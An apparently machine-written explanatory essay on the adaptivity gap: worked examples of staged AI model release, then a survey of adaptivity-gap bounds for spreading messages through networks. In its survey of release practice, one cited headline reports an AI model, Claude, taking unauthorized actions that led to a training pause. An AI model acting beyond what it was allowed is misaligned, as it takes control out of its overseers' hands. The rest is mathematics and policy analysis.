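# Staged release of AI systems and the adaptivity gap: when waiting for usage data beats granting all access at once

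## Committing at once or deciding step by step

In a staged release, a developer opens an AI model to some users, or opens some of its capabilities, and watches what happens before deciding whether to take each further step. The users or capabilities added at one step form a tranche. The alternative is to decide once, either to open the whole model to everyone on the same day or to keep it closed.

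Large developers now face this choice with most of their strongest models. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity functions of its Astra model first to a small group of alpha testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It would widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic also releases models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists phased access among its example safety measures, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A provider can start with registered users and widen access after successful monitoring.

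In its short survey of earlier work, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes Solaiman's gradient of release options, which runs from fully closed through staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to fully open. Shevlane's term "structured access" covers arrangements in which a developer provides capabilities through an interface it controls, so that it can monitor use and revoke access.

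Staged release leaves everyone outside the first group without a useful tool in the meantime, but releasing to everyone at once can cause harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. In stochastic optimisation, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, the adaptivity gap measures the benefit of observing before deciding. Researchers developed it for packing and scheduling problems, so we have to infer what it implies for AI releases, and that inference can fail in several places.

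### Policies, commitments and the gap between them

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do next, and it is adaptive if that choice may depend on what earlier steps revealed. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) represents an adaptive policy as a function π, where ψ is everything observed so far and π(ψ) is the next item to pick. The process stops when π(ψ) is undefined. A commitment, called a non-adaptive policy in the technical literature, is a plan fixed in full before anyone observes anything.

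A release plan is adaptive if some possible observation would change it. A developer who announces that a model will reach a hundred companies in May, a thousand in June and the public in July, and keeps to those dates whatever happens, has committed to the whole plan at the start, even though access expands in stages.

Now take one particular problem, an instance I, with its own options and probabilities. Let ADAPT(I) be the expected value of the best adaptive policy, meaning its average value weighted by the probability of each outcome, and let NONADAPT(I) be the expected value of the best commitment. For a whole class of problems the adaptivity gap is

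gap = sup over I of ADAPT(I) / NONADAPT(I),

where "sup" (supremum) picks out the worst case, the instance in which committing loses the most. One can also compute the ratio for a single instance, as Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, do when they write G(I). The two figures answer different questions. A class with a gap of four may contain thousands of instances in which watching gains nothing at all.

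Where values are positive, the ratio is never below 1, because a fixed plan is an adaptive policy that makes no use of observations. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) points out that when the ratio is close to 1, a planner can have the simplicity of a fixed plan with little loss of value. A high ratio means that good adaptive plans are far better than any fixed plan.

### Where the measure comes from

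Dean, Goemans and Vondrák proposed the adaptivity gap in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (2008). They had presented a first version of the work in 2004, and noted that the idea did not seem to have received explicit attention before. The ordinary knapsack problem is to find the most valuable set of items that fits, when every item's value and size are known. In their stochastic version, the sizes are uncertain, and each becomes known only when the item goes in. The first item that overflows the knapsack counts for nothing and ends the process. The same mathematics describes jobs of uncertain length that have to finish before a deadline.

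One of their examples has three items, each worth 1, and a knapsack of capacity 1. Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6, item 2 always has size 0.8, and item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9, with equal chances wherever there are two sizes. The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3. Item 1 always fits and item 2 fits after it half the time, so the plan yields 1.5 on average. An adaptive packer also begins with item 1 but checks its size before choosing the next item. If the size is 0.2, the packer adds item 2, which exactly fits. If it is 0.6, item 2 cannot fit, so the packer tries item 3, which fits half the time. This raises the average to 1.75, and the ratio is 1.75/1.5, or 7/6.

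Dean and his co-authors proved that the gap is at most four for every instance of the stochastic knapsack. A constant bound was surprising because an optimal adaptive policy can be a decision tree too large to write down. The bound does not hold for every variant of the problem. In *Adaptivity and Approximation for Stochastic Packing Problems*, Dean, Goemans and Vondrák show that when items take up room in d separate dimensions, the best adaptive policy beats the best commitment by a factor of at least √d/2 on some instances.

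Another family of results rests on diminishing returns. A function f that gives a value to each set of items is submodular if an item adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, whenever the set A lies inside the set B and the item e is in neither,

f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B).

Golovin and Krause illustrate this with sensors that each cover part of an area. Adding a sensor helps less when many are already in place, because their ranges overlap. AI access could follow the same pattern. The first security team given a bug-finding model might find the obvious flaws in a widely used program, while the fortieth might find mostly flaws that others have already reported. A function is monotone if adding an item never lowers its value. For a class of stochastic problems with both properties, *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* puts the adaptivity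 gap at exactly e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

If that figure carried over to AI releases, watching usage would improve on the best fixed plan by at most 58 per cent. But the figure depends on monotonicity, and a release that can do harm is not monotone, because adding another tranche of users can lower the total value. The knapsack bound is also hard to apply, because Dean and colleagues assume that item sizes are independent, so observing item 1 reveals how much room is left but nothing about item 2. Tranches of a release are not independent in this way, because they all get the same model, and what a developer learns about it from the first tranche also applies to the second.

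### Two tranches and one unknown

This minimal example uses invented numbers. A developer does not know whether its model is harmless or harmful, but the probability that it is harmless is 0.8. The potential users fall into two equal tranches. Each tranche with access is worth +1 if the model is harmless and −3 if it is harmful. Releasing to the first tranche reveals whether the model is harmful before the developer has to decide about the second.

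| Plan | If harmless (0.8) | If harmful (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to one tranche and stop | +1 | −3 | 0.2 |
| Release to both at once | +2 | −6 | 0.4 |
| Release to one, look, then decide | +2 | −3 | 1.0 |

The best commitment is to release to both tranches at once, which has an expected value of 0.4. Deciding step by step gives 1.0, or 2.5 times as much. The whole gain comes from the case where the model is harmful, which has probability 0.2. The developer then sees the harm in the first tranche and spares the second a loss of 3, which is worth 0.6 on average. A developer who knew whether the model was harmful before releasing anything would get 1.6. The 0.6 difference between this and deciding step by step is the expected harm to the first tranche.

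The second tranche is worth exactly as much as the first, so returns do not diminish here. But the developer's estimate of a tranche's value rises from 0.2 before any release to 1 after good news. Even this small release problem therefore violates adaptive submodularity, the condition that an item's expected gain never rises as observations come in. Many of the guarantees for adaptive plans depend on that condition.

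Suppose a harmful model causes a loss of 6 per tranche instead of 3. Releasing to both tranches now has an expected value of −0.8 and releasing to one has an expected value of −0.4, so the best commitment is no release, worth 0. Deciding step by step has an expected value of 0.4. The first tranche loses 0.4 on average, and the second gains 0.8 on average because it gets access only if the model is harmless. The ratio of 0.4 to 0 is undefined, so one has to use the difference, 0.4.

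The ratio becomes misleading well before its denominator reaches zero. Let L be the loss per tranche. When L is below 4, the ratio is (8 − L)/(8 − 2L), which rises from 2.5 at L = 3 to 20.5 at L = 3.9. Over the same range, the difference between the two plans, 0.2 × L, rises from 0.6 to 0.78. A planner who reported only the ratio would show an eightfold increase in the benefit of watching, although the difference grew by only 30%. The difference peaks at 0.8 when L is 4, where a developer who had to commit at once would be indifferent between a full launch and none. It then falls, reaching zero when L is 8. Beyond that, releasing even one tranche does more harm than the knowledge gained is worth, so the model should stay closed.

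Barak, Berlin and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Knapsack with Costs*, found the same thing in a much more general setting. When each knapsack item has a cost that the planner pays whether or not the item fits, no constant bounds the gap. It grows in proportion to α, the inverse of the worst item's return on investment. The two-tranche example fits this pattern if we treat a tranche's expected benefit (0.8) as its value and its expected harm (0.2 × L) as its cost. Then α is the cost divided by the net benefit (value minus cost), and the ratio is 1 + α/2. The match is loose in one respect, because the paper's model has certain costs and only the sizes are random. Even so, no general theorem caps the ratio when a release is only just worth making.

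This example returns to a loss of 3, but watching the first tranche now catches a harmful model only half the time, with no false alarms. If harm shows, the developer stops. If none shows, the probability that the model is harmful drops from 0.2 to 1/9, which is low enough to continue. The first tranche is still worth 0.2. The second is worth 0.5, which is 0.8 from the harmless case minus 0.3 for the one chance in ten that the model is harmful and goes undetected. Releasing in steps is therefore worth 0.7, compared with 0.4 for releasing everything at once. If q is the probability of catching a harmful model, releasing in steps is worth 0.4 + 0.6q, so its advantage shrinks steadily as observation gets worse but never becomes negative when waiting is free.

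With both changes, a loss of 6 and a detection rate of one half, releasing in steps is worth −0.2, so the best plan is to release nothing. Even the first step is justified only if the detection rate is above two thirds. On these numbers, a developer who stages the release of a potentially very harmful model without good monitoring does worse than one who does not release it, even though staged release has a reputation as the cautious option.

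*Delay.* Suppose finally that delay multiplies the second tranche's whole value by a factor δ between 0 and 1. With half-blind observation, deciding step by step gives 0.2 + 0.5δ, which exceeds the 0.4 from an immediate full launch only if δ is above 0.4. With perfect observation the threshold falls to 0.25. In general the threshold is 1/(1 + 3q), which is about 0.77 for a developer who would catch harm one time in ten. Such a developer should wait only if the delay destroys less than about 23% of the second tranche's value.

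In practice, a longer watch catches more, which raises q, but the added delay lowers δ. In this model, a short watch with q at 0.5 and δ at 0.9 is worth 0.65, and a longer one with q at 0.8 and δ at 0.7 is worth 0.68. We can't tell from the example which of these pairs a real developer faces.

### What the example leaves open

The example assumes that the first tranche reveals the truth about the second, which depends largely on who is in the first. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a paper on AI-generated sexual imagery, recommends staged deployment because developers can watch real users, spot new patterns of misuse and repair safeguards before they publish a model's weights. That works if the early users resemble the later ones. But Astra's alpha testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government. Such testers can show whether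 a model helps defenders and whether its safeguards get in the way. They probably show very little about what criminals would do, so the detection rate q for misuse may be close to zero however long the trial lasts.

Deciding step by step helps only if evidence arrives before the next decision. In the stochastic knapsack problem, an item's size is known as soon as it is inserted. But if a company discovers an intrusion four months after it happened, a developer who decides after three weeks can't use that evidence. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, reported that OpenAI limited its model GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners in June 2026. OpenAI cited uncertainty about unforeseen risks as a reason for a "phased release" and expected broader availability "in the coming weeks". A pause of that length is an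 adaptive policy rather than a timetable only if something that could surface within those weeks would have changed the plan.

Observation also has drawbacks. Barak and Talgam-Cohen, who study policies limited to a fixed number of looks, mention medical tests and sensors as cases in which each look has a price. In the two-tranche example, a perfect look is worth up to 0.6 and a half-blind one up to 0.3. Against that value, a developer would have to weigh the expense of monitoring staff, the benefits that later users forgo, and any harm to the first tranche, though expected values don't show who bears that harm.

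The case for holding back a release is weaker when the release can be reversed. Dean and colleagues assume that an item stays in the knapsack once it is placed there, but a developer can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own servers. O'Brien reports that Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of their public release in June 2026 to comply with a US government directive. Launching to everybody and pulling the model at the first sign of harm is therefore also an adaptive policy, and a strong alternative to waiting. If withdrawal halves the loss from 3 to 1.5 per tranche and observation is perfect, the broad launch is worth 1.0, as much as stepping was in the original example, with no delay for anyone. Stepping with the same power to withdraw is worth 0.5 + 0.8δ, so it is better only if δ is above 0.625, compared with 0.25 in the original example.

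Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer also loses sight of how people use the model, so it may not learn that the release was a mistake, and could not reverse it if it did.

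## Spreading a message through a network when every result can be seen

In the two-tranche release, looking at early results was valuable because it let the developer stop. In influence maximization, looking is useful even though stopping never helps. A planner picks k people to start a message, or to try a product for free, and wants it to reach as many others as possible. *Adaptivity Gaps for Influence Maximization* (de Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) recounts that Domingos and Richardson developed the idea for viral marketing, and that Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos gave it its standard mathematical form in 2003. HEALER, a software agent in use since 2016, applies the step-by-step version to help homeless shelters choose young people to spread awareness of HIV. It picks them in batches and takes the results of earlier batches into account (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2020, *Efficient Approximation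 Algorithms for Adaptive Influence Maximization*).

In the theory, the planner works under ideal conditions. The planner sees every result before making the next choice and knows all the probabilities, and adding another starter never does any harm. The planner can't undo the choice of a starter, because people can't be made to forget a message they have heard.

### Nine people and two starters

In the independent cascade, the usual model of spread, each link from one person to another has its own probability of passing the message on. Someone who hears the message gets one chance to pass it along each of their links, and each attempt succeeds independently of the others. The chances of each outcome are the same if every link is set as live or dead in advance, hidden from the planner. A starter then reaches everyone at the end of a chain of live links. Under full-adoption feedback, the planner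 sees the whole spread from one starter, including the links that failed, before choosing the next.

In an invented network of nine people, Ana always convinces her two friends and convinces Carla with probability 1/2. Carla always convinces her three followers. Ben, who has no link to these seven people, always convinces one colleague. The planner can choose two starters.

| Plan | Ana–Carla link live (1/2) | Ana–Carla link dead (1/2) | Expected reach |
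|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Carla | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ana and Carla | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ana and Ben | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Ana, look, then Ben or Carla | 9 | 7 | 8 |

The two best fixed pairs of starters are Ana and Carla, and Ana and Ben. Choosing Ana and Carla wastes a starter half the time, because Carla would have heard from Ana anyway. Choosing Ana and Ben misses Carla's whole group half the time. A planner who sees how far Ana's message went before choosing the second starter can avoid both mistakes, and reaches 8 people on average instead of 7, a ratio of about 1.14. The planner always uses both starters, so seeing the result only changes who the second one is.

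### Diminishing returns for plans that learn

Golovin and Krause worked out which problems of this kind are easy to plan for. They call the complete hidden truth a realization, φ. Here that is the map of live and dead links. A partial realization, ψ, is the record of the items picked so far and what the planner saw after each pick, and dom(ψ) is the set of items in that record. If f(S, φ) is the value of picking the set S when the truth is φ, the conditional expected gain of a further item e is

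Δ(e | ψ) = E[ f(dom(ψ) ∪ {e}, Φ) − f(dom(ψ), Φ) | Φ agrees with ψ ],

where Φ is the truth seen as a random quantity. In words, it is the average amount that e would add, given everything observed so far. Carla's expected gain is 4 at the start. After Ana's turn it is 0 if the message got through to Carla and still 4 if it did not.

Two conditions follow from this definition. A problem is adaptive monotone if Δ(e | ψ) is never negative, so that on average another pick cannot hurt. It is adaptive submodular if

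Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the observations in ψ and possibly more, and e is not yet among the picks. This is the condition that the two-tranche release broke: an item's expected gain can never rise as the record grows.

Ordinary diminishing returns are not enough to guarantee this. In one of Golovin and Krause's examples, either all the items work or none does, with equal chances, and the value of a set is the number of working items in it. In either case, each item adds the same amount however many the planner already has. But the first item has an expected gain of 1/2, and if it works, the next has an expected gain of 1.

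The independent cascade with full-adoption feedback satisfies the condition. Every link the planner has observed starts from someone who has already heard the message. If the link is live, the person at its far end has heard it too, and if it is dead, it can't carry the message, so a later starter gains nothing from it either way. The links among people who have not heard keep their original probabilities. After each observation, the planner therefore faces the same kind of problem on a smaller network, and no remaining candidate can be worth more than before. The argument depends on the full spread being visible. If news of Ana's attempt came late, Carla's expected gain would drop to 2 and could later rise back to 4.

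### The greedy rule

The adaptive greedy algorithm looks only one step ahead. It computes Δ(e | ψ) for every remaining item, picks the one with the largest value, observes the result, adds it to the record and repeats until it has made k picks. In the nine-person network, the initial values are 5 for Ana, 4 for Carla and 2 for Ben, so the algorithm starts with Ana. It then picks Ben if Carla has heard the message and Carla if she has not, which is the best possible plan for this network.

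The rule doesn't always find the best plan, but Golovin and Krause proved that when both conditions hold, its expected value is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best adaptive policy achieves with the same number of picks.

The proof measures the distance between the greedy rule's value so far and OPT, the value of the best policy. Suppose that, partway through, the planner ran the best policy from scratch on top of the picks already made. By monotonicity the combined result would be worth at least OPT on average. By adaptive submodularity, none of that policy's k picks could be expected to add more than the most promising single item would add now. The distance to OPT is therefore at most k times the largest current gain. The greedy rule takes exactly that largest gain, so each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining distance on average. After k picks the shortfall is at most

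(1 − 1/k)^k × OPT,

which is always less than OPT/e. With two starters the shortfall is at most a quarter, so the guarantee is 75%, and it slides towards 63% as k grows.

A greedy planner with twice as many starters as the best policy is guaranteed about 86% of that policy's value. With the same number of starters, if wrong probabilities distort every expected gain by at most a factor c, the planner is still guaranteed a share of 1 − e^(−1/c), which is 39% when c is 2. Some tolerance for error is necessary because computing a starter's exact expected reach is intractable on large networks.

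Golovin and Krause show that without adaptive submodularity, and under standard assumptions about computation, the share of the best possible value that any fast algorithm can guarantee shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of items. In their hard cases, certain items have no value of their own, but their states together encode the location of a prize. A rule that considers only the next step gives no reason to examine these items.

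### The guarantee is not an adaptivity gap

The 63% figure compares a simple adaptive rule with the best adaptive policy. *Better Bounds on the Adaptivity Gap of Influence Maximization under Full-adoption Feedback* (D'Angelo, Poddar and Vinci, 2020) points out that this doesn't show whether either of them beats committing to a plan in advance. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, appears in both. The adaptivity gap that Asadpour and Nazerzadeh proved for independent items in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* is e/(e − 1), the reciprocal of 1 − 1/e.

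Even when a problem is adaptive submodular, choosing each step after seeing earlier results can be much better than fixing the steps in advance. Golovin and Krause give an example of such a problem, in which the aim is to find a threshold hidden in a row of items using as few tests as possible. Testing an item shows which side of the threshold it is on. With a thousand items, binary search finds the threshold in about ten tests, while any fixed order of testing needs at least 125 on average.

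When the number of starters is fixed at k, the condition implies that the best adaptive policy can reach at most k times as many people as the best single starter, so the gap is at most k. Better limits took longer to find. The proof for independent items does not carry over because cascades from different starters run through the same network, so the planner learns something from Ana's result about what Carla would add.

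Chen and Peng (2019) obtained the first constant bounds, for a few simple network shapes, in *On Adaptivity Gaps of Influence Maximization under the Independent Cascade Model*. D'Angelo and his co-authors then obtained the first bound for arbitrary networks that grows more slowly than n, the number of people. The results of de Azevedo and Hennebelle date from November 2026.

| Shape of the network | Upper bound by 2020 | Upper bound in 2026 |
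|---|---|---|
| Two layers, links only from the first to the second | 1.58 (exact) | 1.58 (exact) |
| Tree with all links leading away from the root | 2 | 2 |
| Tree with all links leading to the root | 3.16, then 2.31 | 2 |
| Any tree, links in both directions | cube root of n | 2 |
| Any undirected network | cube root of n | 5√k |
| Any network | cube root of n | of order log n / log log n |

D'Angelo and colleagues also gave a tighter bound for undirected networks in which few people have more than two contacts. The bound is roughly the square root of the total number of contacts of the people who have more than two.

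The new general bound comes from comparing any adaptive policy with a deliberately wasteful one. The wasteful planner sends out the best batch of k starters, removes everyone they reach, and repeats this with the people who are left until no influential person remains. On average, no batch reaches more new people than the best commitment would reach on the full network. De Azevedo and Hennebelle show that a person's chance of still being influential falls by a constant factor with every batch, so the planner needs few batches. After that, k more starters can add only a little, however anyone chooses them. For a network of a million people, the explicit formula in the proof gives about 16, compared with 100 for the cube root of a million.

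The bound for undirected networks does not depend on n, but it is of little practical use. It improves on the simple limit of k only when there are more than 25 starters, and it then exceeds 25. The general formula gives about 21 even for a network of everyone on Earth. Its proof uses an inequality about random connections that was a conjecture until AI systems helped prove it. ChatGPT also helped de Azevedo and Hennebelle improve their general bound from log n to log n / log log n.

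The largest known gap has also grown. Until 2026 nobody had found a network with a gap above 1.58, so the worst gap for spreading a message might have been the same as for choosing independent items. De Azevedo and Hennebelle ruled this out with a gap of 1 + φ, about 2.618, where φ is the golden ratio. They start with a large tree in which each person has a single link upwards, live with probability 1/2, and only the person at the top counts. A planner who looks begins at the bottom and sees how far each message climbs. When a message stops, nobody below that point can reach the top, so the planner skips them. A planner who chooses each person as often as the first planner does, but without looking, keeps choosing starters below broken links. De Azevedo and Hennebelle then join many copies of the tree through extra people, which turns this difference into a true adaptivity gap.

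The largest possible gap for the independent cascade lies between 2.618 and a bound that grows very slowly with the size of the network. Nobody knows whether a single constant bounds the gap for every network.

### When looking makes a greedy planner do worse

The best adaptive policy is never worse than the best plan fixed in advance, but a simple adaptive rule can do worse than its non-adaptive counterpart. *Adaptive Greedy versus Non-adaptive Greedy for Influence Maximization* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2019) compares the adaptive greedy rule with the non-adaptive version, which picks all its starters by average gain before the message spreads. It describes networks in which the adaptive rule reaches only about 63% as many people as the non-adaptive one.

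In this construction, everyone agrees on the first starter. The planner can then take one of two paths. The good path has k people whose separate audiences together cover nearly everything of value. The first person on the bad path has an audience that overlaps with each of those audiences. Once the planner has picked that person, the next person on the bad path always looks like the best choice, and part of the network never hears the message.

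The choice between the paths depends on a bystander with a modest following. The first starter has a small chance of reaching this bystander, and the first person on the bad path would certainly do so. A planner without feedback takes the good path, because the chance that the bystander has already heard puts the bad path behind by one person, out of audiences that may number in the millions. A planner with feedback almost always learns that the bystander has not heard. This puts the bad path ahead by one person, so the planner takes it. With eleven starters, the planner with feedback ends up with about 71% of the reach of the planner without it, and the figure approaches 63% as the number of starters grows.

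The information in this example is accurate, but the rule acts on a tiny immediate advantage and ignores the later effects of its choice. Chen and colleagues also proved that the rule can do no worse than this. In every model of spread with diminishing returns, the adaptive greedy rule achieves at least 63% of what the best commitment would achieve.

Chen and colleagues offer a cautious alternative. The planner first ranks everybody with the non-adaptive greedy rule, then works down the list and skips anyone who has already heard the message. This never does worse than the non-adaptive rule, though it may do no better. In the nine-person network, Carla and Ben tie for second place. The cautious rule reaches 8 people on average if Carla comes before Ben and 7 if she comes after. Chen and colleagues recommend simulating both adaptive rules on the network in question and using whichever does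 better.

### Models in which looking has no limit

Observing results can also be worth far more than any figure so far if people respond to each other differently. In the triggering model, which covers a broad family of cases, each person has a randomly drawn set of contacts, any one of whom could convince them. Each contact enters that set independently in the independent cascade, while the set has at most one contact in the linear threshold model, another standard case.

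Suppose a network runs five steps down from one person at the top. Each person above the bottom row has five contacts in the row below, exactly one of whom can convince them. The bottom row has 3,125 people, and the planner can start the message only there. If the planner chooses 486 starters in advance, the message reaches the top about 16% of the time. If the planner sees each result before choosing the next starter, the same number succeeds at least half the time, because every failure narrows the search. Once four of a person's contacts have failed, the fifth must be the one who can convince them. With ten contacts and ten steps, the advantage is about a hundredfold, and it keeps growing as those numbers increase.

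In the linear threshold model, unlike the independent cascade model, one contact's failure to pass on the message is evidence about whether another contact will succeed. The linear threshold model is therefore not adaptive submodular.

Chen and colleagues then removed the restriction to the bottom row by building a larger network that mixes the two kinds of response. They used it to show that, for the triggering model in general with full-adoption feedback, both the adaptivity gap and the advantage of the adaptive greedy rule over the non-adaptive one can be arbitrarily large. The construction is far from any real network, since with only two contacts per person it would already contain about 2^8192 people. They left open whether the same holds for the independent cascade, and for the linear threshold model alone when the planner may start anywhere. In the independent cascade, the greedy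 advantage has a constant limit only if the adaptivity gap has one.

### Gains on real networks

The gains in experiments are much smaller than these extremes. Huang and colleagues tested their adaptive method on five real networks, ranging from about 15,000 physics researchers to 4.85 million users of the blogging site LiveJournal. With 500 starters chosen in batches of various sizes, it reached about 12% more people on average than IMM, a leading non-adaptive algorithm. With 50 batches and 50 to 500 starters, it reached around 10% more.

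They also report a gain of about 60% over another non-adaptive algorithm, D-SSA. Much of that gain comes from D-SSA giving up quality for speed, not from observing results. Both non-adaptive methods start from the same information, so the 12% gain is the better guide to what observation adds. The quality of the calculation mattered about as much as the feedback. An adaptive method that used less computation, estimating each batch's reach from a fixed 10,000 samples, did worse than IMM on the three largest networks even though it had access to every result.

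Huang and colleagues simulated the spreads on real networks. They assigned each link a probability of one divided by the number of links leading to the person at its end, rather than measuring how often people convince each other. They also gave the algorithms these exact probabilities, which a real planner would have to estimate.

Huang and colleagues also leave out the time spent waiting for each batch's results. By their figures, a planner with 50 batches would have to decide whether about a tenth more reach is worth waiting 49 times.

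## Spreading a message when results are late, partial or the network is unknown

When a campaign has a deadline, the planner can't wait for the message to finish spreading from each starter and has to choose the next one using partial results. Under myopic feedback, the planner sees which of a starter's direct contacts heard the message, but not whom those contacts told.

### Why seeing one step breaks diminishing returns

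In a 2010 conference paper, Golovin and Krause claimed that the independent cascade stays adaptive submodular under myopic feedback. They later withdrew the claim and gave a counterexample with three people in a row. The first always convinces the second, and the second convinces the third with a probability just below 1, such as 0.99.

The planner picks the first person and sees that the second has heard the message. Picking the third as well would add only 0.01 to the expected reach, because the message will almost certainly reach them anyway. Picking the second person instead reaches nobody new, but it shows whether the link to the third person works. If that link is dead, the third person's expected gain rises from 0.01 to 1. Adaptive submodularity doesn't allow any rise, and this one would be larger if the second link were more likely to work. With full-adoption feedback, the planner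 would have seen the dead link right after the first pick.

Seeing less of the spread can also reduce reach. In a variant of the nine-person network, the uncertain link is one step away from Ana. She still always convinces her two friends, but now one of them, Dan, convinces Carla with probability 1/2. A planner who sees the whole spread from Ana before choosing the second starter still reaches 8 people on average. Under myopic feedback, the planner learns only that the two friends have heard, which was already certain, so the best average falls to 7, the same as for the best fixed pair. Starting with Dan would reveal whether he convinces Carla, but he reaches so few people that the average would drop to 6. The ratio of the best adaptive average to the best fixed average is therefore 8/7 with full feedback and 1 with myopic feedback.

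### A constant limit on what one step is worth

Golovin and Krause conjectured that the greedy rule would still achieve a constant share of the best possible reach. *Adaptive Influence Maximization with Myopic Feedback* (Peng and Chen, 2019) proved this and showed that the adaptivity gap under myopic feedback is between e/(e − 1) (about 1.58) and 4.

Their proof of the upper limit turns an adaptive plan into a commitment. An adaptive plan is a decision tree that branches on what the planner sees, and every path through it ends with a list of starters. Peng and Chen draw one path at random, with the same probability that the adaptive plan would follow it, and commit to the starters on that path. To compare the two plans, they suppose that starters get several independent chances to convince each contact. The adaptive plan with three chances per starter does at least as well as the original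 plan with one, and at most twice as well as the random list with two. Giving the list a second chance at most doubles its reach, so the original adaptive plan does at most 4 times as well as the list with one chance.

The lower bound uses a network with two layers. The audience has m³ people, and each possible group of m² of them has one candidate starter who knows exactly those people. A planner who watches the spread can keep finding a starter whose contacts have all missed the message so far, while a planner who commits in advance has to accept overlaps. Because the message spreads only one step in this network, myopic and full-adoption feedback are the same.

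With myopic feedback, the known limit on the gap is a constant, unlike the one for full-adoption feedback, because the proof can rely on each starter revealing only their own links, independently of the others. A planner with full-adoption feedback can ignore the later steps of the spread, so on any given network the gap with myopic feedback is never larger than the gap with full-adoption feedback.

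D'Angelo, Poddar and Vinci (2020), in *Improved Approximation Factor for Adaptive Influence Maximization via Simple Greedy Strategies*, lowered the limit from 4 to 2e/(e − 1), about 3.16. They compare the best adaptive plan directly with the greedy list, which is chosen before anything is seen, so their argument produces a list that a planner could use. Peng and Chen's random list is only theoretical, because drawing it would require the optimal decision tree. In November 2026 de Azevedo and Hennebelle still gave 3.16 as the best known limit.

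| Method under myopic feedback | Proven share of the best adaptive plan, 2019 | Proven share, 2020 | Highest share still possible as a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy list fixed in advance | 16% | 32% | 61% |
| Adaptive greedy rule | 16% | 39% | 61% |

Peng and Chen also prove that, over all networks, the adaptive greedy rule's worst case is no better than the fixed greedy list's. They take this as a sign that adaptive greedy may bring little benefit when the planner sees only one step. But the proof covers only worst cases, and the rule could still do better on most real networks.

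Combined with the 39% guarantee, their comparison suggests an upper limit on the gap. If the adaptive rule never falls below 39%, neither does the fixed greedy list, and the best commitment is at least as good as that list. The gap would then be at most 1/0.393, or about 2.54. This is an inference from the two theorems, not a published bound. If it is right, seeing whole spreads is worth more in the worst case than seeing first steps, because the gap under full-adoption feedback can reach at least 2.618.

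### Choosing before a spread has finished

A planner can choose how long to wait, from one step to the whole spread. In *No Time to Observe*, Yuan and Tang (2016) make the wait depend on the state of the spread. After each step, the planner calculates each person's probability of hearing the message from the current starters, given what has happened so far, and averages the probabilities that are above zero. If the average is at least a chosen threshold θ, the planner picks the next starter by the greedy rule. Otherwise, the planner waits another step.

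In the network with Dan, seven people may hear the message from Ana. Ana and her two friends hear it for certain, and Carla and her three followers hear it with probability 1/2, so the average share who hear it is 5/7, or about 0.71. A planner with θ = 0.7 picks the second starter at once and reaches 7 people on average. A planner with θ = 0.8 waits two steps, learns whether Carla has heard, and reaches 8.

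A threshold of 1 means waiting for every spread to end, and a threshold of 0 means choosing all the starters at once. Yuan and Tang prove that with threshold θ, the rule achieves at least θ(1 − e^(−1/θ)) of the best adaptive plan's reach. That is 63% for θ = 1, 43% for θ = 0.5 and 25% for θ = 0.25. The formula is too pessimistic for small θ because it goes to zero with θ, while the best single starter alone secures 1/k of the best adaptive plan's reach, where k is the number of starters.

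Many organisations can't wait for each spread to end before starting the next. For example, a company may want to post an advertisement every Monday (Tong and Wang, 2019, *On Adaptive Influence Maximization under General Feedback Models*). In Tong and Wang's model, the planner picks one starter after every d rounds of spreading, and d = ∞ means waiting for each spread to end. They equate d = 1 with myopic feedback, although their planner also watches the older spreads advance and so sees somewhat more than the planner in Peng and Chen's model. The paper also withdraws an earlier claim by Tong and other co-authors that the greedy rule keeps its 63% guarantee on a fixed timetable.

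In place of that claim, Tong and Wang offer a guarantee that depends on how much the planner loses by acting early. For any situation the planner might face, the regret ratio is

α = (expected best gain once the current spread has ended) / (best gain available now).

One round after Ana starts, Carla and Ben would each add 2 people on average. If the planner waited until the end, the best choice would be Ben half the time, adding 2, and Carla half the time, adding 4. That averages 3, so α = 3/2. When only the final reach counts, α is never below 1, because waiting carries no penalty.

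If α is the largest such ratio that can arise under the greedy plan, the plan's expected reach is at least 1 − e^(−1/α) of what any plan on the same timetable achieves. With α = 1, this bound is the familiar 63%. It falls to 49% for α = 1.5, 39% for α = 2 and about 10% for α = 10. The bound doesn't account for any reach lost because of the timetable itself. In the network with Dan and one round of waiting, the greedy plan reaches 7 people, the most any plan on that timetable can reach, but a longer wait would have given 8.

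Computing α exactly requires checking a huge number of possible spreads. Tong and Wang show that a planner can get a safe overestimate by assuming that every untested link from the people already reached is dead. In the example, Carla would then certainly be worth 4, so the overestimate is 4/2 = 2.

A deadline can make acting now better than waiting. Suppose only people who hear the message within one more round count. Choosing Carla now adds 3.5 people on average, because her three followers hear in time and she had only a 50% chance of hearing otherwise. Choosing a starter after that round adds one person. The ratio of the gain from waiting to the gain from acting now falls to 1/3.5, or about 0.29, so the planner should choose now using what is known.

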